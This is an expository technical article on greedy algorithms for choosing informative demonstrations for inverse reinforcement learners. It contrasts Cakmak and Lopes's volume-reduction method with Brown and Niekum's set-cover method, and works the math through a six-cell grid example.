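# Greedy algorithms for choosing informative demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learners

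## How a demonstration limits the possible rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is trying to maximise from the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is optimal, and roboticists use the approach for tasks that people can show more easily than they can specify. Most work treats the demonstrations as given, but some demonstrations are far more informative than others, and a teacher who already knows the reward can choose them. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, repeatedly add the demonstration that rules out the most of the rewards still possible (the volume method). Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the constraints that determine the behaviour and repeatedly add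 the demonstration that covers the most of those still missing (the set-cover method).

Cakmak and Lopes open with a small map on which an agent prefers to travel over green shaded ground on its way to a target. The teacher can start a demonstration from three places. From one, the agent takes the shaded road, and an onlooker can clearly see its preference. From another, the onlooker learns nothing from the route, and from the third, only something about the lengths of the roads. All three demonstrations are optimal, so they differ in how informative they are only because the agent had different alternatives from each start.

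### The decision problem

Both methods work in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of reaching each next state from the current state and action, a reward R(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy gets the highest expected return from every state. A demonstration is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, that follows the teacher's optimal policy. In some experiments it is just a single state and the action taken there.

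A reward function could in principle assign any number to any state, which leaves the learner a great deal to infer. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the problem by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, and w is the list of feature weights. In the driving example, the features might record whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights determine how the driver trades these off. The learner knows φ and has to infer w. The reward can take many forms because a feature can be any function of the state, but someone has to supply the right features.

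Linearity makes the return easy to handle. Let μ(s, a) be the feature expectations: the discounted amount of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on. The expected return from that choice, which the field writes Q(s, a), is then

Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a)

The weights are now outside the sum, which separates the part that depends on the agent's goals, w, from the part that depends on the layout of the world, μ.

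### From one action to one inequality

Suppose the teacher takes action a in state s. If the teacher acts optimally, a must be at least as good as any alternative b, so Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b). Substituting the linear form gives

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

This inequality is a half-space constraint. The difference between the two feature expectations is a fixed vector, so the inequality restricts w to one side of a plane through the origin (a line in two dimensions). A state with four actions gives three such inequalities, one for each action the teacher did not choose.

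The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the set of all weight vectors under which that policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum, using a result from Ng and Russell, find this set by writing the inequality for every state, every optimal action in it and every alternative, then intersecting the half-spaces. Comparing single actions is enough because a policy is optimal exactly when taking one different action and then following the policy again doesn't increase the expected return from any state.

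The constraints for a set of demonstrations are computed the same way, but only from the states and actions in the demonstrations. The rewards that satisfy these constraints form the remaining reward region. This region always contains the policy's whole equivalence class, because its constraints are a subset of those that define the class. Teaching shrinks the region towards the class.

A half-space learner takes it as certain that each demonstrated action is at least as good as every alternative, and infers nothing else from it. Brown and Niekum state this assumption explicitly, and both methods need it. Recent work uses the same form of inequality. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend it to other kinds of feedback, such as a person's preference between two trajectories. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans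 Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) has a robot teach a person, and builds its constraint by comparing whole policies from the demonstration's starting state.

### Why many weights explain the same behaviour

Even a learner who has seen the teacher's action in every state usually cannot recover w. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every return equally and changes no choice, so if w is consistent with the demonstrations, every positive multiple of w is too. Cakmak and Lopes confine the weights to a hypercube for this reason, to give the rewards a scale. The all-zero reward is also consistent with any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Most of the inequalities also have slack. If the teacher avoids a puddle because its penalty is five times that of dry ground, a penalty six times that of dry ground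 would produce the same path.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing one of the many possible rewards. Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem with an algorithm that looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. This guarantees a return close to the expert's under the unknown reward, but they note that the algorithm may not recover the reward itself.

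The ambiguity gets worse when the reward need not take the linear form. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) allows a separate reward for every state and action, and calls the set of all rewards that fit an expert the "feasible set". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of such rewards for experts who act slightly randomly but favour better actions. Adding a certain kind of term that depends only on the state, called a potential, doesn't change the expert's behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can reveal it.

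How much ambiguity remains also depends on the world in which the teacher acts. Larian and colleagues compare two small grids that have the same white and grey cell types and the same true reward but different layouts. Every reward that fits the optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits the optimal behaviour in the second, but some rewards fit only in the second. A teacher confined to the second grid cannot rule out those extra rewards by giving more demonstrations.

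### The six-cell grid

Brown and Niekum work through an example small enough to check by hand, a grid with two rows and three columns. The upper left cell is terminal. The top middle cell is grey and the other five, including the terminal one, are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Moves never fail, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. Each step in a white cell gives a reward of w0, each step in the grey cell gives w1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

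The teacher's policy avoids the grey cell when it can. From the top right cell it goes down, left, left and up, although the direct route (left, left) is two steps shorter. For this to be optimal, the long way must pay at least as much as the short way:

w0 + 0.9·w0 + 0.81·w0 + 0.729·w0 + 0.6561·w0 ≥ w0 + 0.9·w1 + 0.81·w0

Cancelling w0 and 0.81·w0 from both sides leaves 0.9·w0 + 0.729·w0 + 0.6561·w0 ≥ 0.9·w1. Dividing by 0.9 gives (1 + 0.81 + 0.729)·w0 ≥ w1, that is,

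2.539·w0 ≥ w1

The other constraint comes from the teacher's willingness to finish. In the bottom left cell the teacher goes up into the terminal cell and collects w0 + 0.9·w0. It could have walked into the wall first and gone up afterwards, for w0 + 0.9·w0 + 0.81·w0. Finishing at once is at least as good only if 0 ≥ 0.81·w0, so

w0 ≤ 0

The reward for a white cell is zero or negative, and the penalty for the grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white cell. In the plane with axes w0 and w1, the two inequalities define a wedge with its point at the origin.

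The grid produces fifteen inequalities in total, one for each of the three rejected actions in each of the five non-terminal cells. Working through them all gives the following.

| Cell | Teacher's action | Feature expectations of that action (white, grey) | Constraints from the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle (grey) | left | (0.9, 1) | w0 ≤ 0; w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 |
| Top right | down | (4.0951, 0) | w0 ≤ 0; w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 |
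| Bottom left | up | (1.9, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| Bottom middle | left | (2.71, 0) | w0 ≤ 0; w1 ≤ w0 |
| Bottom right | left | (3.439, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |

Twelve of the fifteen reduce to w0 ≤ 0. The constraint w1 ≤ w0 adds nothing once the two main ones hold: when w0 is zero or negative, 2.539·w0 is no larger than w0, so any w1 below the one is below the other. The same goes for w1 ≤ 0.1·w0. A constraint that can go without changing the region is redundant, and here thirteen of the fifteen can go. (Brown and Niekum's algorithm finds the redundant ones by linear programming.)

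Whether a constraint is redundant depends on the other constraints. A demonstration that starts in the bottom right cell and goes left, left and up never visits the top right cell, so the learner has only w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0, and w1 ≤ w0 is no longer redundant. Brown and Niekum report these two constraints for their less informative demonstration. They allow equal weights, such as w0 = w1 = −1. Every cell then has the same reward, and the demonstrated path is one of the shortest paths to the goal. But under those weights, an agent in the top right cell would go straight through the grey cell.

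A demonstration that starts in the top right cell instead contains all of the earlier path, plus one extra decision at the beginning. The demonstrator moves down even though the route to the left is shorter, which implies that 2.539·w0 ≥ w1. This rules out equal negative weights, because setting both to −1 would require −2.539 ≥ −1. The remaining reward region matches the equivalence class of the whole policy, so no further demonstration can shrink it.

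In the table, the single step "top right, down" already gives both constraints because μ is calculated assuming that the agent then behaves as the teacher does and heads for the terminal cell. A learner who saw only that step and knew nothing about what followed could still suppose that white cells have positive reward and that the agent intends to keep moving among them forever. The full trajectory rules this out because it shows the agent reaching the terminal cell.

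Strictly inside the wedge, the teacher's action is the only best one in every cell, but on the edge some actions tie, and a learner may break the ties badly. For example, the weights w0 = 0, w1 = −1 lie on the edge. They satisfy both constraints and make the teacher's policy optimal, but any policy that lingers on white cells is also optimal, because white cells have zero reward.

### The teaching problem

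Since the learner cannot recover w exactly, Brown and Niekum do not ask for that. They judge the learner by policy loss, the return given up when the learner follows its own inferred policy and the teacher's reward does the scoring:

Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\*·(μ(π\*) − μ(π̂))

Here w\* is the teacher's weight vector, ŵ is the one the learner infers, π\* and π̂ are the corresponding optimal policies, and μ(π) is the feature expectations of a policy averaged over the possible starting states. The teaching problem is to find the smallest set of demonstrations D such that a learner who infers ŵ from D has a loss of at most ε. With ε = 0, the learner must do as well as the teacher. The size of D can be measured in trajectories or in state-action pairs, and the choice affects comparisons between methods that show long paths and methods that show single steps. Larian and colleagues keep the loss tolerance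 in their 2026 version and average the loss over several environments.

In the grid example, the loss depends on the learner as well as on the demonstrations. Let the teacher's weights be w0 = −1 and w1 = −4, and suppose the learner sees only the path from the bottom right. A learner that infers (−1, −2) acts as the teacher does in every cell but the top right one. From there it goes through the grey cell and gets a return of −5.41, compared with about −4.10 for the teacher, a loss of 1.31. If the five non-terminal cells are equally likely starting points, its average loss is 0.26. A learner that infers (−1, −1) fits the demonstration equally well, but it is also indifferent between going up and going left in both the bottom middle and the bottom right cell. If it chooses between the two actions with equal probability each time, its average loss is 0.90. With a tolerance of 0.5, the demonstration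 is therefore enough for the first learner but not for the second. The demonstration from the top right rules out both sets of inferred weights.

To solve the problem exactly, the teacher would have to try sets of demonstrations, running the learner's inference and computing the loss for each. With n candidate demonstrations there are 2ⁿ sets. The six-cell grid, with one candidate per starting cell, has 32 sets. A nine-by-nine grid with one candidate per cell has 2⁸¹, or roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴. Trying small sets first helps only when a small set is enough, because 81 candidates form about 26 million sets of five and about 1.9 trillion sets of ten. Cakmak and Lopes face the same combinatorial problem, although they aim to reduce uncertainty about the weights rather than the loss itself.

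Both methods therefore choose greedily. A greedy algorithm scores every candidate by how much it would add to the demonstrations already chosen, takes the best one, and repeats, without reconsidering earlier picks. Choosing ten demonstrations out of 81 this way requires computing 765 scores. An early pick may combine poorly with later ones, and the final set can be larger than necessary. The volume method scores a candidate by how much of the remaining reward region it removes, and the set-cover method by how many new non-redundant constraints it adds. On the six-cell grid, both methods choose the path from the top right first, and no other demonstration adds anything after that.

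## Choosing demonstrations that remove the most reward volume

The volume method chooses the path from the top right because it leaves the smallest region of possible rewards. Each region is a cone that widens without end from the origin, so it has no finite size to compare. Cakmak and Lopes therefore require every weight to lie between −M and M. This confines the possible rewards to a hypercube (a square for two features, a cube for three), and a region's size is the fraction of the hypercube it fills.

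The value of M does not affect which demonstration removes the most volume. Every constraint plane passes through the origin, so doubling M scales the cone and the hypercube by the same factor, and the cone's share of the hypercube's volume stays the same.

### Estimating the share by sampling

With two features the share is a matter of school geometry. With more it soon becomes hard to compute exactly, so Cakmak and Lopes estimate it. They draw N weight vectors uniformly at random from the hypercube, test each one against every inequality that the demonstrations D imply, and count those that pass:

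G(D) = (sampled vectors that satisfy every constraint from D) / N

Cakmak and Lopes maximize the negative of this quantity, while Brown and Niekum minimize it directly, and the resulting demonstrations are the same. Without the minus sign, G(D) is easier to read because it is 1 before the teacher has shown anything and falls as demonstrations rule out rewards.

If the learner starts with a uniform prior, treating every reward vector in the hypercube as equally likely, then G(D) also estimates the probability that a reward drawn from that prior is still possible after the learner has seen D. A half-space learner only rules rewards out, so its beliefs after D are uniform over the remaining region, and each halving of that region gives it one bit of information. Demonstrations that leave an eighth of the hypercube therefore give it three bits. For this learner, minimising the remaining volume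 is equivalent to maximising the information about the weights.

The estimate's sampling error matters most when the region is small. If the true share is p, the typical error with N samples is √(p(1−p)/N), which is 0.7 percentage points for p = 4.9% and a thousand samples. The smallest share in Cakmak and Lopes' experiments is 0.06%, and a thousand samples would on average include less than one vector from a region that small. Reducing the error to a tenth of that share takes about 167,000 samples.

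### The greedy loop

The teacher starts by computing the optimal policy from the true weights, along with the feature expectations that go into the constraints. When the policy prescribes a single action in each state, the rest is a short loop:

1. From every possible start state, generate the trajectory that follows the teacher's policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Add that trajectory's constraints to those already in force and estimate the share of the hypercube that would remain.
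3. Give the learner the trajectory that leaves the smallest share.
4. Stop if the share has fallen below a threshold set by the user. Otherwise go back to the first step.

The teacher needs to draw the random vectors only once. A vector that violates an inequality stays excluded, so each new round has to test only the remaining vectors.

When a policy chooses at random between equally good actions, one start state can produce many optimal trajectories. Cakmak and Lopes (2012) average the score over the trajectories from each start state and choose the state with the best average. They then sample K trajectories from that state and keep the one that shrinks the region most, if any of them shrinks it. Brown and Niekum's version of the algorithm skips the averaging, samples K trajectories from every start state, and keeps the best one overall. The two versions can choose different start states.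 For example, one start state might have two equally likely trajectories that leave 2% and 20% of the region, while another always leaves 10%. The averages are 11% and 10%, so Cakmak and Lopes's version chooses the second state, while Brown and Niekum's will usually find the trajectory that leaves 2%.

The algorithm doesn't use the learner's responses, so the teacher can choose all the demonstrations in advance. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) classes it as non-interactive for this reason. The paper also notes that the algorithm assumes the learner sees enough demonstrations to estimate the teacher's feature expectations reliably. A learner with poor estimates would draw slightly different planes from the ones the teacher scored.

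### The six-cell grid by area

The six-cell grid has two reward weights, each between −1 and 1, so its hypercube is a square of area 4. The demonstration from the top right cell leaves only the rewards with w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0. Inside the square, these form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−1/2.539, −1) ≈ (−0.394, −1). Its area is ½ × 0.394 × 1 = 0.197, which is 4.9% of the square.

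The weaker demonstration, from the bottom right cell, has w1 ≤ w0 in place of the stricter limit. Its triangle has corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −1), an area of 0.5 and a share of 12.5%. The learner is left with about two and a half times as many possible rewards. The same calculation for every start cell gives the full set of scores for the first round:

| Start cell | Path | Constraints that shape the region | Area left | Share left |
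|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | down, left, left, up | w0 ≤ 0; w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | 0.197 | 4.9% |
| Bottom right | left, left, up | w0 ≤ 0; w1 ≤ w0 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Bottom middle | left, up | w0 ≤ 0; w1 ≤ w0 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Top middle | left | w0 ≤ 0; w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | 0.95 | 23.75% |
| Bottom left | up | w0 ≤ 0 | 2 | 50% |

A single inequality always removes exactly half of the hypercube, as in the last row, because for every vector on one side of a plane through the origin, its negative lies on the other side. A demonstration removes more than half only by combining inequalities that cut at different angles. Here the useful combination is w0 ≤ 0 with a limit of the form w1 ≤ r·w0. For r of 1 or more, the share left is 1/(8r), so a path that showed the grey cell to be at least ten times as bad as a white one would leave 1.25%.

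The shares depend a little on the shape of the box. A square extends further towards its corners than along its axes, so rewards with weights of similar size count for more. Larian and colleagues, who also measure ambiguity by volume, instead use all weight vectors of length at most 1. In two dimensions these form a disc, where a wedge's share is proportional to its angle, so the wedges of 21.5° and 45° take up 6.0% and 12.5%. The top right is still better, but by a smaller margin. Changing the shape could reverse the order of two closely matched demonstrations, and we can't say which is better without an agreed prior over rewards.

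### Four navigation tasks

Cakmak and Lopes tested the method on two small maps, simple enough for people to understand the tasks at a glance. Each square that isn't an obstacle has exactly one of three features. The first map has one goal, a star in one corner, and its ground is light grey and dark grey. The second has two goals with positive weights, a star and a diamond in separate corners, and its ground is all light grey. Each map is used for two tasks, which differ only in their weights. Cakmak's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, gives the weights and reports the same results.

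| Task | Weights | What the optimal agent does | Demonstrations chosen | Share of rewards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | star 2, light −1, dark −1 | takes the shortest path to the star | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | star 2, light −1, dark −10 | takes long light routes to avoid dark ground | 1 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | star 1, diamond 1, light −1 | goes to the nearer goal | 2 | 0.035 |
| 4 | star 1, diamond 2, light −1 | goes to the diamond even from somewhat further away | 2 | 0.027 |

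In Task 1 the chosen path starts at the furthest point on the map that has two equally long routes to the star. In Task 2 the algorithm moves the start to a point where the extra length of the light route almost outweighs the higher cost of dark ground, but the agent still takes the light route. The Task 1 start would be a poor choice here, because a learner could explain the resulting path by assuming that both kinds of ground have the same cost.

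These starting points lie close to places where the agent would be indifferent between actions. When the chosen action is only slightly better than the alternative under the teacher's weights, w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) is close to zero and the true weight vector lies just inside the constraint plane. The demonstration then rules out rewards that differ only a little from the true one in the wrong direction. When the chosen action is much better, the plane is far from the true weights and a wide range of wrong rewards remains possible. In the six-cell grid, with true weights of −1 and −4, the long way round from the top right beats the route through the grey cell by 1.31. This limits the reward more tightly than the decision in the bottom middle cell, where the teacher's action beats going up through the grey cell by 2.70.

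Even on the same map and with one demonstration each, the share left over varies by a factor of more than 250 between tasks, from 0.16 in Task 1 to 0.0006 in Task 2. The reason is probably the same as for the 1/(8r) rule. A long detour around dark ground fits only rewards in which dark ground is much worse than light ground, which are rare in the hypercube, while a shortest path fits a great many rewards. The smaller G in Task 2 therefore doesn't mean that the teacher did a better job there, and a threshold tuned on one task can be useless on another.

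Tasks 3 and 4 need two demonstrations because the learner has to infer the relative value of the two goals, and one path bounds it from only one side. For example, suppose the star and the diamond are at opposite ends of a corridor, ten steps apart, and the agent can move left or right, with no discounting. Let s and d be the weights of the star and the diamond, and c the penalty for a grey cell. With the weights of Task 4 (s = 1, d = 2, c = 1), an agent five steps from the star goes to the diamond, because that gives 2 − 5 = −3 and going to the star gives 1 − 5 = −4. An agent four steps from the star goes to the star, because that gives 1 − 4 = −3 and going to the diamond gives 2 − 6 = −4.

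Every path in the corridor implies c ≥ 0, because turning back wastes two steps. Most start cells imply nothing else, and a demonstration from any of them leaves half of the cube. The two cells in the middle say more:

- From five steps away the agent passes up the star at equal distance, so d ≥ s. Together with c ≥ 0 this leaves 25%.
- From four steps away it passes up the diamond, which would cost two more grey cells, so d − s ≤ 2c. Together with c ≥ 0 this leaves 41.7%.

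The greedy teacher starts with the path from five steps away. After seeing only that path, the learner can still believe that the star has a large negative weight and that the agent is running away from it. Cakmak and Lopes give this as the reason for the second demonstration in Task 3. Adding the path from four steps away reduces the share to 16.7%, and no other path reduces it further. The two chosen starts are adjacent, on either side of the point where the agent's choice changes.

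### Chosen starts against random starts

Cakmak and Lopes compared the selected demonstrations with demonstrations from random start states. Both followed the optimal policy, so only the starting points differed. They tracked the remaining uncertainty and also trained a learner with Neu and Szepesvári's 2007 gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, then measured the share of its actions that matched the true policy.

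The learner needed far fewer demonstrations to reach a good policy in all four tasks when the algorithm chose them. The algorithm chose one demonstration in Tasks 1 and 2, where random starts needed on average about 16 times as many to reach a similar performance. It chose two in Tasks 3 and 4, where random starts needed about 8 times as many. Both ratios come to about 16 random demonstrations, which is also the last number marked on the horizontal axis of the learning curves in both the paper and the thesis, so the ratios are best read as rough. Cakmak and Lopes report that the tasks with less balanced weights, 2 and 4, were harder to teach.

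The learner's actions are stronger evidence for the algorithm than the remaining uncertainty is. The algorithm minimises that uncertainty directly, so it should do better on this measure than a teacher who isn't trying to reduce it. The learner used its own method to infer a reward from the demonstrations, and it still benefited. The baseline was weak, though, because random starts on a map with one or two interesting junctions will mostly miss them. The tests also used only a handful of hand-drawn maps with three features, so they don't show how large the gain would be elsewhere.

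### What the volume score is good for

Reward volume can be measured for any set of demonstrations, even one that is far from complete. A teacher limited to three demonstrations can therefore run the loop three times, stop, and see how much volume each demonstration removed. Cakmak's thesis states the method's guarantee for this setting, as a theorem about greedy choice for a given number of demonstrations.

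A count of constraints is a blunter guide when the budget is short. In the corridor, two non-redundant constraints fix the behaviour, d ≥ s and d − s ≤ 2c, and each of the two middle cells supplies one. The set-cover method scores the two paths equally. The volume method prefers the one that leaves 25% to the one that leaves 41.7%, because it registers how much of the hypercube a constraint removes as well as whether the constraint is new. Both methods end up with the same two demonstrations, so the difference matters only to a teacher who has to stop after one. (A smaller region is no promise of a smaller policy loss, since volume takes no account of which of the surviving rewards would lead the learner astray.)

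The method also explains what makes a demonstration informative, in terms people can use without computing anything. According to Cakmak and Lopes, a good teacher shows the range of decision points that matter for the task, and the best paths are those on which the agent makes a sensible choice between real alternatives. A path teaches almost nothing if every reasonable reward would lead to the same behaviour. They turned this into written advice for human teachers and tested whether it helped.

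More recent work tends to keep volume as a measure but not as the rule for choosing demonstrations. Larian and colleagues choose demonstrations by set cover, then use the volume of the remaining region to compare kinds of feedback under a fixed budget. They consider demonstrations, comparisons (a person says which of two trajectories is better), corrections (a person supplies an improved version of what the robot did) and emergency stops. On one small grid with a budget of five, demonstrations left the smallest region and emergency stops the largest. A demonstration contributes an inequality for every alternative to the chosen action in each state it visits, while each comparison, correction or emergency stop contributes only one.

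They then varied the budget from 1 to 20. A single demonstration already cut the region down to a narrow wedge around the true reward, and further ones changed it little. Comparisons left a wide region at first and a similarly narrow one at around 15 to 20, while corrections and emergency stops still left wide wedges at 20. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region, because a person can rank two bad trajectories against each other, which a demonstration never does. So demonstrations have the largest advantage when the teacher can give only a few, which is also when the choice of start state matters most.

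When the learner chooses the demonstrations, it uses information gain instead of volume. It doesn't know the true reward, so it can't compute which demonstration will leave the smallest region and has to average over the answers it might get. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score possible requests this way and let the learner ask for whole trajectories, where most earlier work asked for the action in a single state. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information gain to choose the environment. After a warm-up in which the expert demonstrates under each set of dynamics in turn, its algorithm asks for the next demonstration under the dynamics with the largest information gain. This took substantially fewer demonstrations than passive selection in experiments limited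 to linear rewards and small environments with finitely many states.

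## Choosing demonstrations that cover every needed constraint

A teacher who knows the reward knows in advance the region that complete teaching would leave, which is the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy. The volume method doesn't use this class and measures only how much of the hypercube is left. Brown and Niekum instead work out the constraints that form the class's boundary and look for a few trajectories that together contain all of them. The remaining region then matches the class exactly.

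They justify this target with a proposition about policy loss. A learner whose inferred weights lie in the class loses nothing under the teacher's reward, provided the inferred reward differs between at least some states. This nearly follows from the definition, since the teacher's policy is optimal under every weight vector in the class. The proposition can fail on the edge of the class, where a learner can break ties badly even though its reward distinguishes between states, as with the weights w0 = 0 and w1 = −1 in the six-cell grid. It holds away from the edge, and a learner that favours rewards under which the demonstrated actions are clearly best won't end up on the edge.

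### Successor features

The teacher first solves the decision problem once, to get the optimal policy under the true weights. The constraints then require the feature expectations μ(s, a) for every state and action. Simulating many long trajectories would estimate them, but Brown and Niekum use an exact recursion. Let μ(s) be the feature expectations of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Then

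μ(s) = φ(s) + γ·E[μ(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows the policy's action in s

μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ·E[μ(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows action a in s

These are Bellman equations. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation usually sets the value of a state equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Here each feature plays the role of a reward, as *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. The paper calls these expectations successor features, and the idea extends Dayan's successor representation of 1993. If each possible transition has its own feature, the successor features are the expected discounted number of times the agent makes each transition.

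*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the matrix form:

Ψ = (I − γT)⁻¹Φ

Φ has a row for each state and a column for each feature, T holds the policy's state transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of Ψ is one μ(s). If a single column of rewards replaces Φ, the same formula gives the value of every state, so computing feature expectations is the same as evaluating one policy for several rewards at once. On a nine-by-nine grid with eight features, the teacher solves one system of 81 equations for eight right-hand sides. This is much easier than finding the optimal policy because it requires no search over actions.

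In the six-cell grid, we can compute μ without the matrix. The terminal cell has μ = (1, 0), for one white cell and no grey ones. The bottom left cell leads straight to it, so its μ is (1, 0) + 0.9·(1, 0) = (1.9, 0). The bottom middle cell is one step earlier, so its μ is (1, 0) + 0.9·(1.9, 0) = (2.71, 0). Continuing back along the path gives (4.0951, 0) for the top right cell.

The teacher rejects going left from the top right. That action leads into the grey cell, where μ is (0.9, 1), so its feature expectations are (1, 0) + 0.9·(0.9, 1) = (1.81, 0.9). Subtracting these from the feature expectations of the teacher's action gives (2.2851, −0.9), so the constraint is 2.2851·w0 − 0.9·w1 ≥ 0. Dividing by 0.9 recovers 2.539·w0 ≥ w1, so there is no need to write out and compare whole paths.

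### Reducing the list

With the feature expectations in hand, the teacher lists the difference vector for every state, every optimal action in it and every alternative. Most of this list is clutter. The definition pairs each optimal action with itself as well as with its rivals, which produces vectors of zeros, and many of the other vectors differ only in length. Brown and Niekum therefore divide each vector by its length and delete duplicates and zeros. Twelve of the fifteen constraints on the six-cell grid have difference vectors that point along (−1, 0), with lengths from 0.59 to 2.79, and after this step only one of them is left. That leaves four constraints in total:

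| Constraint | Unit vector | Cells that produce it | Result of the redundancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 ≤ 0 | (−1, 0) | all five | keep |
| w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | (0.930, −0.366) | top right | keep |
| w1 ≤ w0 | (0.707, −0.707) | bottom middle | drop |
| w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | (0.100, −0.995) | top middle | drop |

The redundancy test takes one constraint v·w ≥ 0 off the list and solves

minimise v·w over all w such that u·w ≥ 0 for every other vector u still on the list

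This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. If the minimum is 0, the other constraints already force v·w to be at least 0, so the constraint is redundant and stays off the list. If v·w can be negative, the constraint excludes some weights that the others allow, and it goes back on the list. In that case the program has no finite minimum, because every constraint plane passes through the origin, so doubling w satisfies the same constraints and doubles the negative value. Adding a limit such as v·w ≥ −1 makes the minimum finite without changing whether the constraint is redundant.

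To test whether w1 ≤ w0 is redundant, the program minimises w0 − w1 under the other three constraints. Since w1 is at most 2.539·w0, the difference w0 − w1 is at least −1.539·w0, which can't be negative when w0 ≤ 0. The minimum is therefore 0, and the constraint can be removed. The constraint w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 has to stay, because the weights (−1, −1) satisfy all the other constraints but make 2.539·w0 − w1 equal to −1.539.

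Redundancy can also be seen without a linear program, because a constraint is redundant exactly when its vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of the other constraints' vectors. For example, w1 ≤ w0 is redundant because its vector (1, −1) equals (2.539, −1) plus 1.539 times (−1, 0).

Brown and Niekum make a single pass through the list and delete each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. If they tested every constraint before deleting any, they would find two copies of w0 ≤ 0 redundant because of each other and delete both.

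### The set cover problem

The teacher now has a short list of constraints and must find a few trajectories that together contain them all. This is the set cover problem. Suppose a conference needs interpreters for six languages. Ana speaks French, German and Spanish. Boris speaks Polish, Greek and Arabic. Clara speaks French, German, Polish and Greek. The smallest team that covers all six is Ana and Boris.

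In general, the problem is to find the fewest sets (the languages each interpreter speaks) that together contain every element (every language needed). The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The usual shortcut is greedy, which means always hiring the person who adds the most missing languages. Here Clara is hired first because she adds four. Spanish and Arabic are still missing, so Ana and Boris must both be hired too, and the greedy team has three people when two would be enough.

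For the teacher, the elements are the non-redundant constraints and the sets are the candidate trajectories. A trajectory covers a constraint if one of its steps produces the same unit vector. Brown and Niekum generate the candidates by following the optimal policy for H steps from every possible start state, m times from each. They set m to 1 if the policy is deterministic, though where moves can fail, repeated runs from the same start could still differ. The rest of the algorithm, which they call Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), is a loop:

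1. For each candidate, count the constraints it contains that are still missing.
2. Show the learner the candidate with the highest count.
3. Cross its constraints off the list.
4. Stop if the list is empty. Otherwise go back to the first step.

Counting constraints is enough even though the aim is to eliminate wrong rewards. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) helps explain why through a similar problem. Its learner copies the teacher's actions without inferring a reward, scoring each action with a weighted sum of features. The elements to cover are the wrong weight vectors, and a demonstrated action covers all the weights it eliminates. There are infinitely many wrong weight vectors, so the paper makes the problem finite by working with the feature vectors instead.

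Both greedy methods for inverse reinforcement learning choose demonstrations that eliminate wrong weight vectors, of which there are infinitely many. The volume method estimates how much of this set the demonstrations have already eliminated. The set-cover method instead uses a finite list of non-redundant constraints. Any weight vector outside the equivalence class violates at least one of these constraints, so trajectories that cover the whole list eliminate every wrong weight vector.

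### Running the method on the small examples

On the six-cell grid, the list has two constraints, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0. The trajectory from the top right covers both and scores 2, while the other four cover only w0 ≤ 0 and score 1 each. The teacher shows the trajectory from the top right, which empties the list, so the algorithm stops after one round. These scores are coarser than the volume method's, which were between 12.5% and 50% for the same four trajectories.

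One demonstration is enough because of the redundancy test. Without it, the list of constraints would have four entries. The path from the top right covers three of them, but w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 comes only from the decision in the grey cell, which the teacher visits only if it starts there. The algorithm would therefore add a second demonstration from the grey cell, which would give the learner no new information. On larger grids, Brown and Niekum found that skipping the test made the demonstration sets nearly four times as large.

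Larian and colleagues, who apply the set-cover method to several environments and kinds of feedback, instead list every distinct constraint that any candidate piece of feedback could produce in any training environment, including redundant ones. By that definition, the six-cell grid would again take two demonstrations if taught through demonstrations alone. Their approach can guarantee that every constraint on the list is covered, but a teacher who only cares about behaviour also has to cover constraints that don't affect it.

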